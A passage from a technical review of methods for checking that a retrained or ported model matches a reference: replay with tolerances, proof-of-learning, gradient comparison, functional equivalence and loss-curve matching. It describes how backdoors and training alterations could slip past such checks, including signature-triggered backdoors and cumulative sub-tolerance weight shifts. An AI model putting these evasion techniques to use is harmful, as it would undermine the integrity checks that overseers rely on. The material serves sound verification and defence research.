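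They then trained 100 models, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when all sources of randomness varied, including the initial weights and data order. On average, two of the one-bit models disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test pictures, compared with 10.7 percent for two models with different seeds. Results were similar for a small language model, with 17.7 percent disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.4 percent after new seeds. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task, where the figures were 0.30 and 0.56 percent.

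The instability comes from the networks' layered structure. In a linear model, which has no hidden layer, a one-bit change barely affected training, and the finished models agreed on every test image. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable again.

How far two training runs diverge depends largely on how much training remains after they first differ, and the start of training is not especially fragile. When Summers and Dinneen kept everything identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the randomness vary, the final models differed almost as much as when it varied from the start. The variation shrank gradually as they made the runs split later.

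These were small models that saw the same data hundreds of times, so the percentages do not apply to a large language model that reads most of its text once. But the problem persists with later software. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, runs with the same seed and deterministic settings still diverged across three types of Nvidia GPU. To accept such honest rebuilds, a tolerance on the finished weights might have to be almost as wide as the distance between two runs with different seeds, and it would then also accept many models trained on somewhat different data. Part of that distance has no effect on behavior, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function.

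### Replaying one segment at a time

The differences have less time to grow if a verifier checks training one segment at a time. The developer saves checkpoints W₀, W₁, …, W_m during training. To check segment i, the verifier loads W_{i−1}, trains on the data that the developer declared for that segment, and compares the result, Ŵ_i, with the saved W_i. For the next segment, the verifier loads the developer's W_i, so the differences start again from zero. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) builds on this procedure to check whether large training runs followed agreed rules.

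Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

relative error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)]

If the original run and the replay each moved the weights by 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the relative error is 2 percent. Using relative error makes segments from different phases of training easier to compare, because the weights usually move less when the learning rate is low.

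A tolerance τ is useful only if it fits into a gap:

honest drift < τ < effect of the alteration

The verifier can measure the reproduction error by replaying a segment several times on different machines. It is harder to measure how small an alteration can be and still do harm. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule, which sets the tolerance above the reproduction error and far below the distance between complete runs that differ in their random choices. That upper limit rules out very loose tolerances, but an alteration much smaller than the distance between two unrelated runs can still plant a backdoor.

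The verifier also applies the tolerance separately to each segment. A developer who shifts the weights by slightly less than τ in the same direction in each of 100 segments could move them by almost 100τ in total. Every replay would pass, because each one starts from a checkpoint that already contains the earlier shifts.

### The effect of one swapped sequence

How wide the gap is depends on the alteration. A very small one would be to replace a single training sequence in one batch. The optimizer works with the mean of the gradients g₁, …, g_B of the B sequences in the batch. If somebody replaces one sequence, the mean shifts by

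(g_new − g_old) / B

A typical OPEN-1B batch has B = 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The gradient lengths below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose g_new and g_old each have length 10 and are at right angles, and the mean gradient has length 1. Then g_new − g_old has length √(10² + 10²), about 14.1. Dividing by 1,152 gives 0.012, so the swap changes the mean gradient by 1.2 percent. If g_new and g_old have length 5 instead, the change is 0.6 percent.

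With the simplest update rule, the weights after that step shift by the same fraction of the step's length. A verifier who replays the step can therefore detect the swap if drift between honest runs stays below about 1.2 percent of the step's length. Most optimizers for language models rescale each weight's gradient, so for them this figure is only a rough guide.

Longer segments make this harder. Over the 100 steps between two of OPEN-1B's full checkpoints, the swap still contributes 0.012 of a step's length, but every step adds rounding differences. If these are independent and each has size r, they add up to about √100 · r = 10r, so r has to stay below 0.12 percent of a step. This calculation omits the magnification that Summers and Dinneen found, which affects both the swap and the rounding.

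Whether real drift is that small depends mostly on the number format and the hardware. When Gensyn changed only the way it added gradients, the differences were tiny enough that one swapped sequence would still be detectable. At the other extreme, Rhyner and colleagues saw losses differ by about 1 percent in ordinary four-bit training on chips from two vendors. Loss and weights are different quantities, but weight drift of that order could easily hide one swapped sequence. The distance between two sets of weights also doesn't identify its cause, since a faulty chip can make weights drift too.

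### Proving that somebody did the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned segment replay into a protocol intended to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, and to let a client check work sent to other people's computers. During training, the developer records the weights every k steps, the settings, the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp, so that nobody else can claim to have published it first.

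The verifier first checks the initial weights. If they were random, they must pass a statistical test for the distribution the developer named. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and replays the segments with the largest few movements in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reason that ordinary training changes the weights in small steps, while a forger who wants to save computation will have to bridge larger gaps. They argue that working backwards from the finished weights to reconstruct a run takes at least as much work as training, and they report that honest proofs pass despite variation in hardware and software.

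The protocol is designed to catch people who skipped the training computation, so it is poorly suited to detecting altered toolchains. A run with an altered toolchain still does all of that computation, and its segments need not contain unusually large weight changes. The suggested tolerance is also loose. One rule of thumb from Jia and colleagues is to set it to the average of a few gradient updates. In the example above, a tolerance of one ordinary step would be about 80 times as large as the effect of the swapped sequence.

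Choosing segments at random avoids the first problem, but a small sample easily misses rare alterations, as in exact replay. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, points out that the attacker may also put far more training into an altered segment than the record shows. Selecting segments with large weight changes should help, but Berghoff warns that the attacker could adjust the neighboring checkpoints to even out the change.

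Later research showed that people can forge proofs that rely on a tolerance. One response is to eliminate the tolerance through exact replay, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* does. According to the paper's comparison, a stricter form of proof-of-learning that compares weights at every step would reduce the error rate, but not to zero, and would take more than 140 times as much storage as recording the rounding.

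### Proving which data went into a model

Choi and colleagues keep the tolerance and add other checks. Their more demanding aim, which they call proof-of-training-data, is to let a verifier establish which data produced the model, even if the developer is willing to use more computation to cheat than it used for the original training.

The first addition requires the developer to derive the seed from a hash of the entire dataset and a freely chosen number that allows several runs on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document produces a completely different order, so a developer cannot easily design documents to suit weights that the run will reach later.

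The second addition is a cheap test for every segment, based on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the degree of memorization is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where the held-out texts are ones the model never trained on. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of open language models, M was on average highest at the checkpoint directly after the segment that contained the text, and then faded. Checkpoints that the developer invented, or made by blending two others, lack this pattern. Testing 1 percent of the texts costs about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run.

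The verifier can use the same effect to detect missing data. The verifier computes how much M rose for each text during the segment, then finds the level below which a tenth of the held-out texts fall. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, but about a tenth of any skipped texts should, because they behave like held-out ones. If 4 percent of the declared texts fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 40 percent of them. With GPT-2, the test distinguished complete segments from segments missing as little as 5 percent of the data. It gave no tight limit on the skipped share for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, but worked for the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion.

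Extra data are harder to find, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In one segment they secretly added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent computer code. The memorization test detected neither addition, but the weights moved visibly further in that segment than in its neighbors. When the researchers replayed the segment, the result was further from the saved checkpoint than honest reruns were from each other. Replay also revealed a smaller addition, 1/32 of a segment, with the 70-million-weight Pythia model.

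This is good evidence that a weight tolerance can catch substantial additions. But 5 percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 24.6 million tokens, 6,000 times as many as in one swapped sequence of OPEN-1B. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance.

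### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent reply to the forgeries, changes what the verifier measures. In its setting, a company pays a provider to adapt an existing model to the company's data. The verifier replays a segment as before to obtain its own final weights. It then computes two gradients on the same batch of declared data, one at its own weights and one at the provider's, and compares them entry by entry.

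A small shift δ in the weights changes the gradient by approximately H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A shift in a direction where the loss curves sharply therefore changes the gradient much more than a shift of the same length in a nearly flat direction. The Euclidean distance between the original and shifted weights is the same in both cases.

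OVIG sorts the differences between the gradient entries and checks 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, for both the absolute and the relative differences. Su and colleagues ran honest training on nine Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD, recorded the largest differences, and used them to calculate a limit for each percentile. They tripled these limits for the attack tests. A segment fails if any percentile exceeds its limit.

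The test rarely rejected honest runs. The researchers calibrated the limits on 100 steps, without the safety factor, then checked 3,000 further steps for two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The highest false rejection rate was 0.433 percent. Differences between honest runs were usually largest early in training, so limits calibrated early remained valid later. With the safety factor, limits calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1 percent of segments from another.

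Su and colleagues tested OVIG by altering 200 of 1,000 segments in four ways: leaving out one of ten parts of a batch, reusing an old gradient, secretly computing in lower precision, and changing part of the input. OVIG detected every alteration, with segments of up to 4,000 steps, and rejected no unaltered segments. With one-step segments, the altered gradients exceeded the limits by average factors of about 700 to more than 2 million.

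The alterations behind these seemingly enormous factors each affected a large share of the mean gradient. Leaving out one of ten parts shifts the mean gradient by a tenth of the difference between that part and the average of the others. In a pretraining batch of 1,152 sequences, a swapped sequence has a weight of only 1/1,152. The results are therefore more informative about adapting a model with small batches than about pretraining one.

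In a harder test, the attacker knew the limits and added to each gradient a pull towards a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the verifier's check allowed. Su and colleagues selected the inputs on which the model was least certain, where small pushes were most likely to succeed. They compared OVIG with a Euclidean tolerance on the weights, calibrated in the same way on honest runs. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

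| Model | Steps per segment | Weight distance | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| BERT-large (language) | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 2,000 | 11% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The weight tolerance became less useful as segments grew longer, which fits the earlier calculation. This matters because long segments save storage. In a projected run of a million steps that trains one matrix of Qwen3-4B, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the record from about 100 terabytes to about 50 gigabytes. However, the researchers used their own version of the weight tolerance in this comparison, and a per-layer or relative distance might have done better.

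OVIG's limits are empirical, and a substantial change to the model, software or hardware could invalidate them. Su and colleagues also restrict their claim to alterations visible in the gradient on the declared data. A backdoor might not be visible there, because the declared data may not contain its trigger. The targeted attack in their experiments aimed at individual ordinary inputs and used no trigger.

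## The same output on every input

People who use a model deal with its outputs and seldom with its weights. A third criterion therefore ignores the weights and requires the rebuild to respond exactly as the reference model does, whatever anybody enters. Two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs X if

f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for every x in X

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this definition and notes that networks with different architectures can satisfy it, as can two sets of weights for the same architecture. For a language model, X contains every text the model can take in at once, and f(x) gives the probability of every possible next token. Comparing these probabilities is better than comparing finished answers, because chatbots usually draw each token at random, so one model can answer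 the same question differently twice.

### Equivalence, fidelity and accuracy

Research on model theft separates functional equivalence from two weaker kinds of similarity. A thief who can send questions to a company's model may want a copy that does the task well, or one that behaves like the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define these two goals for inputs drawn from some distribution:

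accuracy = P(the copy's answer is correct)

fidelity = P(the copy's answer is the same as the original's)

Suppose the original answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right may miss ten different questions, in which case the two agree on only 80, a fidelity of 80 percent. A copy with 100 percent fidelity on this test repeats all ten of the original's mistakes, but it could still disagree with the original on a question outside the test. Functionally equivalent models have 100 percent fidelity on every possible distribution of inputs.

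How often a copy agrees with the original can depend heavily on the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues had a classifier label small pictures of clothes and trained copies on those labels. When the copies used the original's seeds, so that GPU nondeterminism was the only remaining source of randomness, agreement was 93.7 percent on ordinary test pictures, 73.6 percent on pictures altered slightly to provoke mistakes, and 65.7 percent on random pixels. With different seeds, the figures were 93.4, 67.1 and 60.2 percent. Sharing seeds made almost no difference on the test set, and agreement there was a poor guide to agreement on unusual inputs.

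### Different weights, one function

Models can also agree on every input although their weights look unrelated. A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two such neurons:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(−x + 4)

At x = 1 the neurons produce 1 and 3, and the output is 3·1 + 5·3 = 18. Now swap the neurons:

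f(x) = 5·ReLU(−x + 4) + 3·ReLU(2x − 1)

The output is still 18 at x = 1, and it is unchanged for every other x. But the stored weights have changed from (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5) to (−1, 4, 5, 2, −1, 3). The Euclidean distance between these lists is √76, or about 8.7, which is more than the norm of the original list (about 7.5). The swapped network would therefore fail a weight comparison under any sensible tolerance.

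Scaling has a similar effect. For any positive number a, ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z). Someone can therefore multiply everything that enters a neuron by a and multiply its output by 1/a. With a = 10, the first neuron becomes

0.3·ReLU(20x − 10) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1)

No series of questions could show which version is running, so Jagielski and colleagues regard recovering a network's exact weights from its answers as impossible. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ versions of a simple network with three layers of 512 neurons.

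Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have more of these symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) go through them part by part in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The feed-forward layers compute W₂·φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the activation function. Reordering the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way leaves the output unchanged. The scaling symmetry holds if φ is ReLU but not if it is GELU, a smoother function that many language models use.

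The attention layers consist of several heads, which each collect information from other parts of the text. The layer adds up their contributions, so the order of the heads does not matter. Within a head, two matrices W_Q and W_K determine how strongly one word attends to another, but in the standard design only their product W_Q·W_Kᵀ affects the result. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ, because

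W_Q·M·M⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

In the simplest case, this doubles the first matrix and halves the second. The same change can be made to the two matrices that produce the head's output.

All these equalities hold in exact arithmetic. On a real machine, reordering neurons changes the order of the sum in the next layer, so rounding can change the last digits of the output. A test for strictly equal outputs could therefore reject a model that differs only in the order of its neurons. Scaling by 10 can also cause rounding, while scaling by a power of two normally doesn't because it leaves the digits unchanged.

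*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaker forms of equivalence. ε-equivalence requires the two models' outputs to differ by less than a small number ε on every input in the set. Top-1 equivalence requires only that both models rank the same answer first on every input.

### Matching the neurons of two runs

Nothing makes training runs with different seeds put their neurons in the same order. Two models could therefore have learned the same thing but stored it differently, and researchers have tried to check for this by matching the neurons of one model to those of the other.

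Matching can reveal how closely related two models' solutions are, but it cannot make the models functionally equivalent, because it leaves each model's outputs unchanged. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, which started one bit apart, disagreed on about a tenth of the test pictures. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on language models in which a new seed for the final stage of training changed about 8 percent of the answers on a test of logical inference between sentences. A single such disagreement shows that two honest runs produced different functions.

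Ainsworth and colleagues' fastest useful method compares only weights. It takes one layer at a time, holds the others fixed, and pairs each neuron in model A with a neuron in model B so that the weights going in and out are as similar as possible overall. It repeats this until nothing improves, which takes between seconds and a few minutes. The researchers then blend A with the rearranged model B′ and measure how much worse the blends perform:

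barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)·A + λ·B′) − ½·(L(A) + L(B′))

Here L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

The two-neuron network shows why the order matters for this test. Averaging its original and swapped weights produces two identical neurons, each contributing 4·ReLU(0.5x + 1.5). At x = −2, both versions of the network give 30, but their average gives 4. Matching the neurons before averaging gives back the original network.

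Matching reduced the barrier to zero for classifiers of handwritten digits. For the ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, it did so only after Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, matching shrank the barrier by 67 percent. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the first successes also depended on a particular kind of normalization layer, a restriction that later work removed.

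Theus and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, which have a larger set of symmetries. Between small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.00. Between two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2, it fell from 4.35 to 0.41, which is still large for a language model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means that the typical probability of the correct next token drops by about a third. The researchers reached 0.41 by training the alignment itself to make the blended model perform well. When they matched only the weights, a barrier of 1.57 remained.

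Even a barrier of zero is weak evidence that two models compute the same function. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that very wide networks can be connected without matching, or even after a random shuffle, if the blended model's confidence is corrected. Its outputs then closely resemble an average of the two models' outputs, which suggests that both computations continue side by side. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, merged two networks that had clearly learned different functions, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on clothes.

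Kiss and colleagues moved the weights of wide ResNets a tenth of the way towards a matched partner, and accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Even this small gain would not have occurred if matching had made the weights identical. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons in five GPT-2 models with different seeds. Across 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. The rest may have no one-to-one match.

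Most of this work compares models with different seeds. A rebuild that reuses the reference model's seed and initial weights starts with its neurons in the same order, so neuron reordering probably explains less of the difference between the two models.

### Where the criterion fits

If a rebuild's bits match the reference model's and it runs on the same deterministic software, it is functionally equivalent without further testing. An honest retraining whose bits differ will almost certainly fail a test of functional equivalence. The test therefore adds little to decisions about retrained models.

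This test suits tasks in which the weights already exist and an engineer changes only their form, such as converting a model to another file format, porting it to another chip or compiling it into a faster program. The original model's output is the correct answer for every input, so any difference larger than rounding error is a mistake. The engineer can also check each part separately, confirming that every weight is intact or in a known new position and that each operation still computes the same thing.

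Someone who has both models' weights can sometimes prove that the outputs stay close. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a method for small networks that matches the neurons of the copy with those of the original, compares their weights and calculates an upper limit on the difference in the outputs. Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff passes a whole region of inputs through two networks and tracks how much their values could differ at each layer. It is designed for networks with similar weights, such as a network before and after pruning (removing weights that contribute little). On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose tool. A retrained model's weights are usually not similar enough to the original's for this method to be effective.

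No known method can decide in reasonable time, for every pair of networks, whether they give the same output on every input. Jagielski and colleagues construct two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a puzzle, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Deciding whether the networks ever differ therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard. Teuber and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks. Deciding whether two of them are top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete, though a disagreement is easy to confirm once found. These are worst-case results, and a port with unchanged weights can still be easy to check.

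### What random queries can establish

A tester without access to the weights has to rely on sampling. Suppose two models disagree on a fraction p of the inputs. The chance that N independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is

(1 − p)^N

The chance of seeing no disagreement in N queries falls below 5 percent once p, the fraction of inputs on which the models disagree, exceeds about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A tester who sees no disagreement in N queries can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/N. For a million queries, the limit is about three in a million. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports tests on a billion inputs, which would lower the limit to about three in a billion.

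But p is a probability under the tester's own way of choosing inputs. The calculation gives no information about inputs that this procedure practically never produces, which are the ones a backdoor would act on. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can return zero for all but a tiny fraction of its inputs. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, 30 hidden neurons are enough to confine the nonzero response to about one input in 10²⁴. A billion random queries would almost certainly miss it.

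Testing with realistic inputs instead of random ones makes the test more relevant to ordinary use, but an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. Tests of compiled models have the same weakness, since a compiler could have inserted the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a tester who chooses each query in light of earlier answers can still miss a difference between two models, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

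Their first result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In outline, the company adds a component to the model that checks whether inconspicuous details of the application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. They prove that an efficient tester (one whose testing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) who can only query the two models has at most a negligible probability of finding an input on which they differ. To find one, the tester would in effect have to forge a signature. A little further training does not reliably remove the backdoor, because the company can build it to survive.

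A tester checking for functional equivalence may query a clean reference model alongside the suspect one and still learn nothing, though someone who can read the weights might notice the extra component.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second result holds even against testers who can read everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple learning methods. One of them, random Fourier features, passes each input through a large set of randomly chosen waves and trains only the final layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the waves from a rigged distribution. Telling this distribution from the prescribed one would require solving a problem as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be intractable. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random neurons,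 under a different hardness assumption. Nobody has shown that either construction works with the methods developers use to train large language models.

Both results apply to examining a finished model, and neither rules out checking how it was made by replaying the training. If a company adds a signature checker that the recipe does not mention, an honest replay will produce a model without it, and the bits will differ. The rigged random numbers are harder to catch this way, because a replay that reuses them will match perfectly.

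The verifier must therefore ensure that the developer did not choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, that the developer could prove they were properly drawn, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest. Using a short published seed and a standard generator, as in OPEN-1B, should also prevent most of this manipulation, because the developer can choose among seeds but cannot set individual numbers.

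Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem harder when the client relies on the company's expertise as well as its computers, because the company then also writes the training recipe, which a replay does not check.

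## Matching loss curves

Nearly every training program logs the loss as it runs, so a developer who kept no checkpoints or hashes often still has a loss curve. To test a rebuild, someone plots its loss and the reference run's loss against the training step and checks whether the two curves match, exactly or within a margin. The check takes almost no work and doesn't require access to the reference model's weights.

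*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Michigan and the Chinese company ByteDance, describes how engineers usually check a new version of their training software. Before relying on it, they start it from the same checkpoint and seed as a run they know to be good, then compare the loss, the size of the gradient and similar readings. If the readings match, they gain confidence in the new version; otherwise they look for a bug.

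### What one point on the curve averages over

For a language model, the loss at one step is an average over all T tokens in the batch:

L = −(1/T) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that really came next, and so on. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Researchers often report the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.35 nats is a perplexity of about 28.5.

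In a typical step of OPEN-1B, T is about 4.7 million. If something raised the loss on one of the 1,152 text windows by one nat, the average would rise by only 0.0009. Changes can also cancel, since a model that gets worse at French and better at code may have the same average as before. Because the program computes the loss before it updates the weights, an error in the backward pass or the optimizer cannot affect the curve until the next step.

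Some batches are harder than others, so a loss curve jitters. If both runs read the same batches in the same order, their curves jitter together, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the jitter. If the order differs, subtracting step by step is of little use, and it is better to compare smoothed curves or the loss on a fixed set of texts that neither model trained on.

### When the honest difference is exactly zero

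If two honest runs use deterministic software, the same hardware setup and the same seed, their losses match to the last digit at every step. The tolerance can then be zero, and any deviation needs an explanation.

A training fault at ByteDance shows how small the difference between two loss curves can be. The company was training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off because the size of the gradient looked wrong. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the loss curve of a correct run from that of the faulty one. The difference was exactly 0 at step 3,080 and 0.00001 at step 3,081, on a loss of between 4 and 5. That gap would be invisible on an ordinary plot, and a log with four decimal places probably wouldn't have shown it either.

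Experienced engineers spent five days on the problem, repeating the run, switching features on and off and replacing kernels, without success. The symptom misled them because it appeared at different steps and in different layers each time they reran the job. They also focused on the forward pass where it appeared, although the error had occurred in the preceding backward pass.

The cause was a kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. The kernel had been in PyTorch for seven years and had a race condition, meaning its result depended on which of several threads finished first. The race condition corrupted a few rows of the table on one GPU, and only for rare combinations of tokens. The loss at step 3,080 still matched because the program had computed it before the backward pass went wrong. In the next step the model used the damaged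 rows, and the error spread to other GPUs.

Exact subtraction can therefore locate a fault to within a step. But because the loss is a single number, the engineers could not tell from it which of the many operations in that step had failed.

### Comparing two runs inside a step

Zhou and colleagues rank comparisons by strictness. The least strict, behavioral alignment, requires overall results, such as accuracy or the loss curve, to be statistically consistent. Numerical alignment compares numbers inside the model, such as a layer's output, and allows small differences, while bitwise alignment allows no differences at all.

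They consider numerical alignment unreliable because no single tolerance suits every quantity. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, but the same difference in the loss may point to a serious bug. Their debugging tool, OpGuard, therefore looks for the first operation at which two runs differ in any bit. It works in four steps:

1. It runs both programs briefly and lists the operations they share, such as an attention block. The programs may divide the work among kernels differently, as long as these operations should produce the same numbers.
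2. It fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs add their results.
3. During the full run, it condenses the inputs and outputs of each operation into 32-bit fingerprints.
4. It lines up the fingerprints of the two runs and reports the first operation where they disagree.

OpGuard does not control the timing of threads. Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct kernel gives the same bits whichever thread finishes first, so they treat any kernel that doesn't as a bug. Most training software doesn't meet this standard, so someone judging a rebuild would usually have to treat differences caused by atomic additions as acceptable.

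ByteDance's engineers have used OpGuard on 20 failures in production that simpler methods had not resolved. The table shows six of them.

| Fault | Step of first difference | Time to diagnose by hand | Time with OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition in the embedding kernel | 3,080 | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Faulty chip flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong part of the model | 4,232 | 14 days | 30 minutes |
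| Custom kernel read memory before other threads had finished writing | 220 | 8 days | 5 minutes |
| GPUs added their results in a different order | 1 | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Resuming from a checkpoint reset the optimizer's step counter | 1 | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Two programs divided the same data into different numbers of bins | 1 | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The speedup is probably smaller than the table suggests. The manual times run from the first report to a proposed fix, while the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long it took to open the results and confirm the cause. The OpGuard times do not seem to include rerunning the training with the tool on, which slows training by 25 to 45 percent in the usual mode and 80 to 95 percent in the most thorough one.

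In 13 of the 20 cases, the runs differed at the first step. A verifier who replayed a few steps from any checkpoint would have a good chance of noticing faults like these. The embedding fault and the two caused by faulty chips first appeared after thousands of steps, so a short replay could easily miss them. An engineer who expected identical bits would call the changed order of addition in the table's fourth row a fault, but it is legitimate variation in a rebuild whose recipe does not specify how the GPUs communicate.

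Zhou and colleagues also tested how a tolerance affects OpGuard's accuracy. They repeated their analysis of the 20 failures without controlling the sources of nondeterminism, and let the tool ignore small differences. It identified the right operation in 10 cases with a tolerance of 0.00001, and in only 7 with a tolerance of 0.001.

OpGuard is limited as a check on someone else's training because it can detect a fault only if the fault recurs in the replay. One fault that appeared in a run on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512, because the smaller run happened to leave out the broken machine. It is also easy to change a table without changing its fingerprint. OpGuard combines the table's bits by XOR, which ignores their order, so swapping two rows leaves the fingerprint the same. Accidental errors rarely go undetected this way, but an attacker could design changes that do, so a verifier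 who suspects deliberate tampering should use cryptographic hashes instead.

### How far apart honest curves lie

Without deterministic software, the tolerance has to cover the spread between honest runs, which is smallest when they share a starting point, a seed and a data order. In *TrainSDC*, a study of hardware faults, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by repeating fault-free runs of two language models with 135 and 124 million weights. At the final step, the losses of any two repeats differed by at most 0.00046 nats for one model and 0.00039 for the other. At the worst step, they differed by 0.0093 and 0.0032. A tolerance based on the final step would therefore reject honest runs if applied to the whole curve. Each run covered fewer than 1,000 steps, and the spread could be larger in longer runs.

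Changing the random seed widens the spread in loss further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens. They fitted a curve to the results and predicted that an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43 nats. Across three seeds, the prediction changed by at most 0.02 nats. Three seeds are few, and the variation is in an extrapolated loss rather than in the losses of finished runs, but it suggests that differences of about a hundredth of a nat are normal at this scale.

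The same study contains good evidence that two models with the same loss can still differ. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their seeds and averaged their predictions. With three models of 300 million weights each, the averaged predictions had a lower loss than the 3.43 nats predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging would not have helped if the models had all learned the same thing, so each had evidently learned something the others had not.

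MLPerf Training, an industry competition to train a given model to a set quality as fast as possible, has to allow for the spread between seeds because competitors write their own software. The organizers require several runs per entry and compare how much data these runs need to reach the target with how much the organizers' reference program needs. They reject an entry that needs significantly less data, since its software has probably changed the mathematics of the training. They accept an entry that needs more, because this only slows the competitor down. A test for rebuilds would also have to reject runs that need significantly more data, as an altered toolchain may well make a model learn more slowly.

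Such a statistical test also needs repeated runs, which few developers of large models can afford.

### Faulty chips behind normal curves

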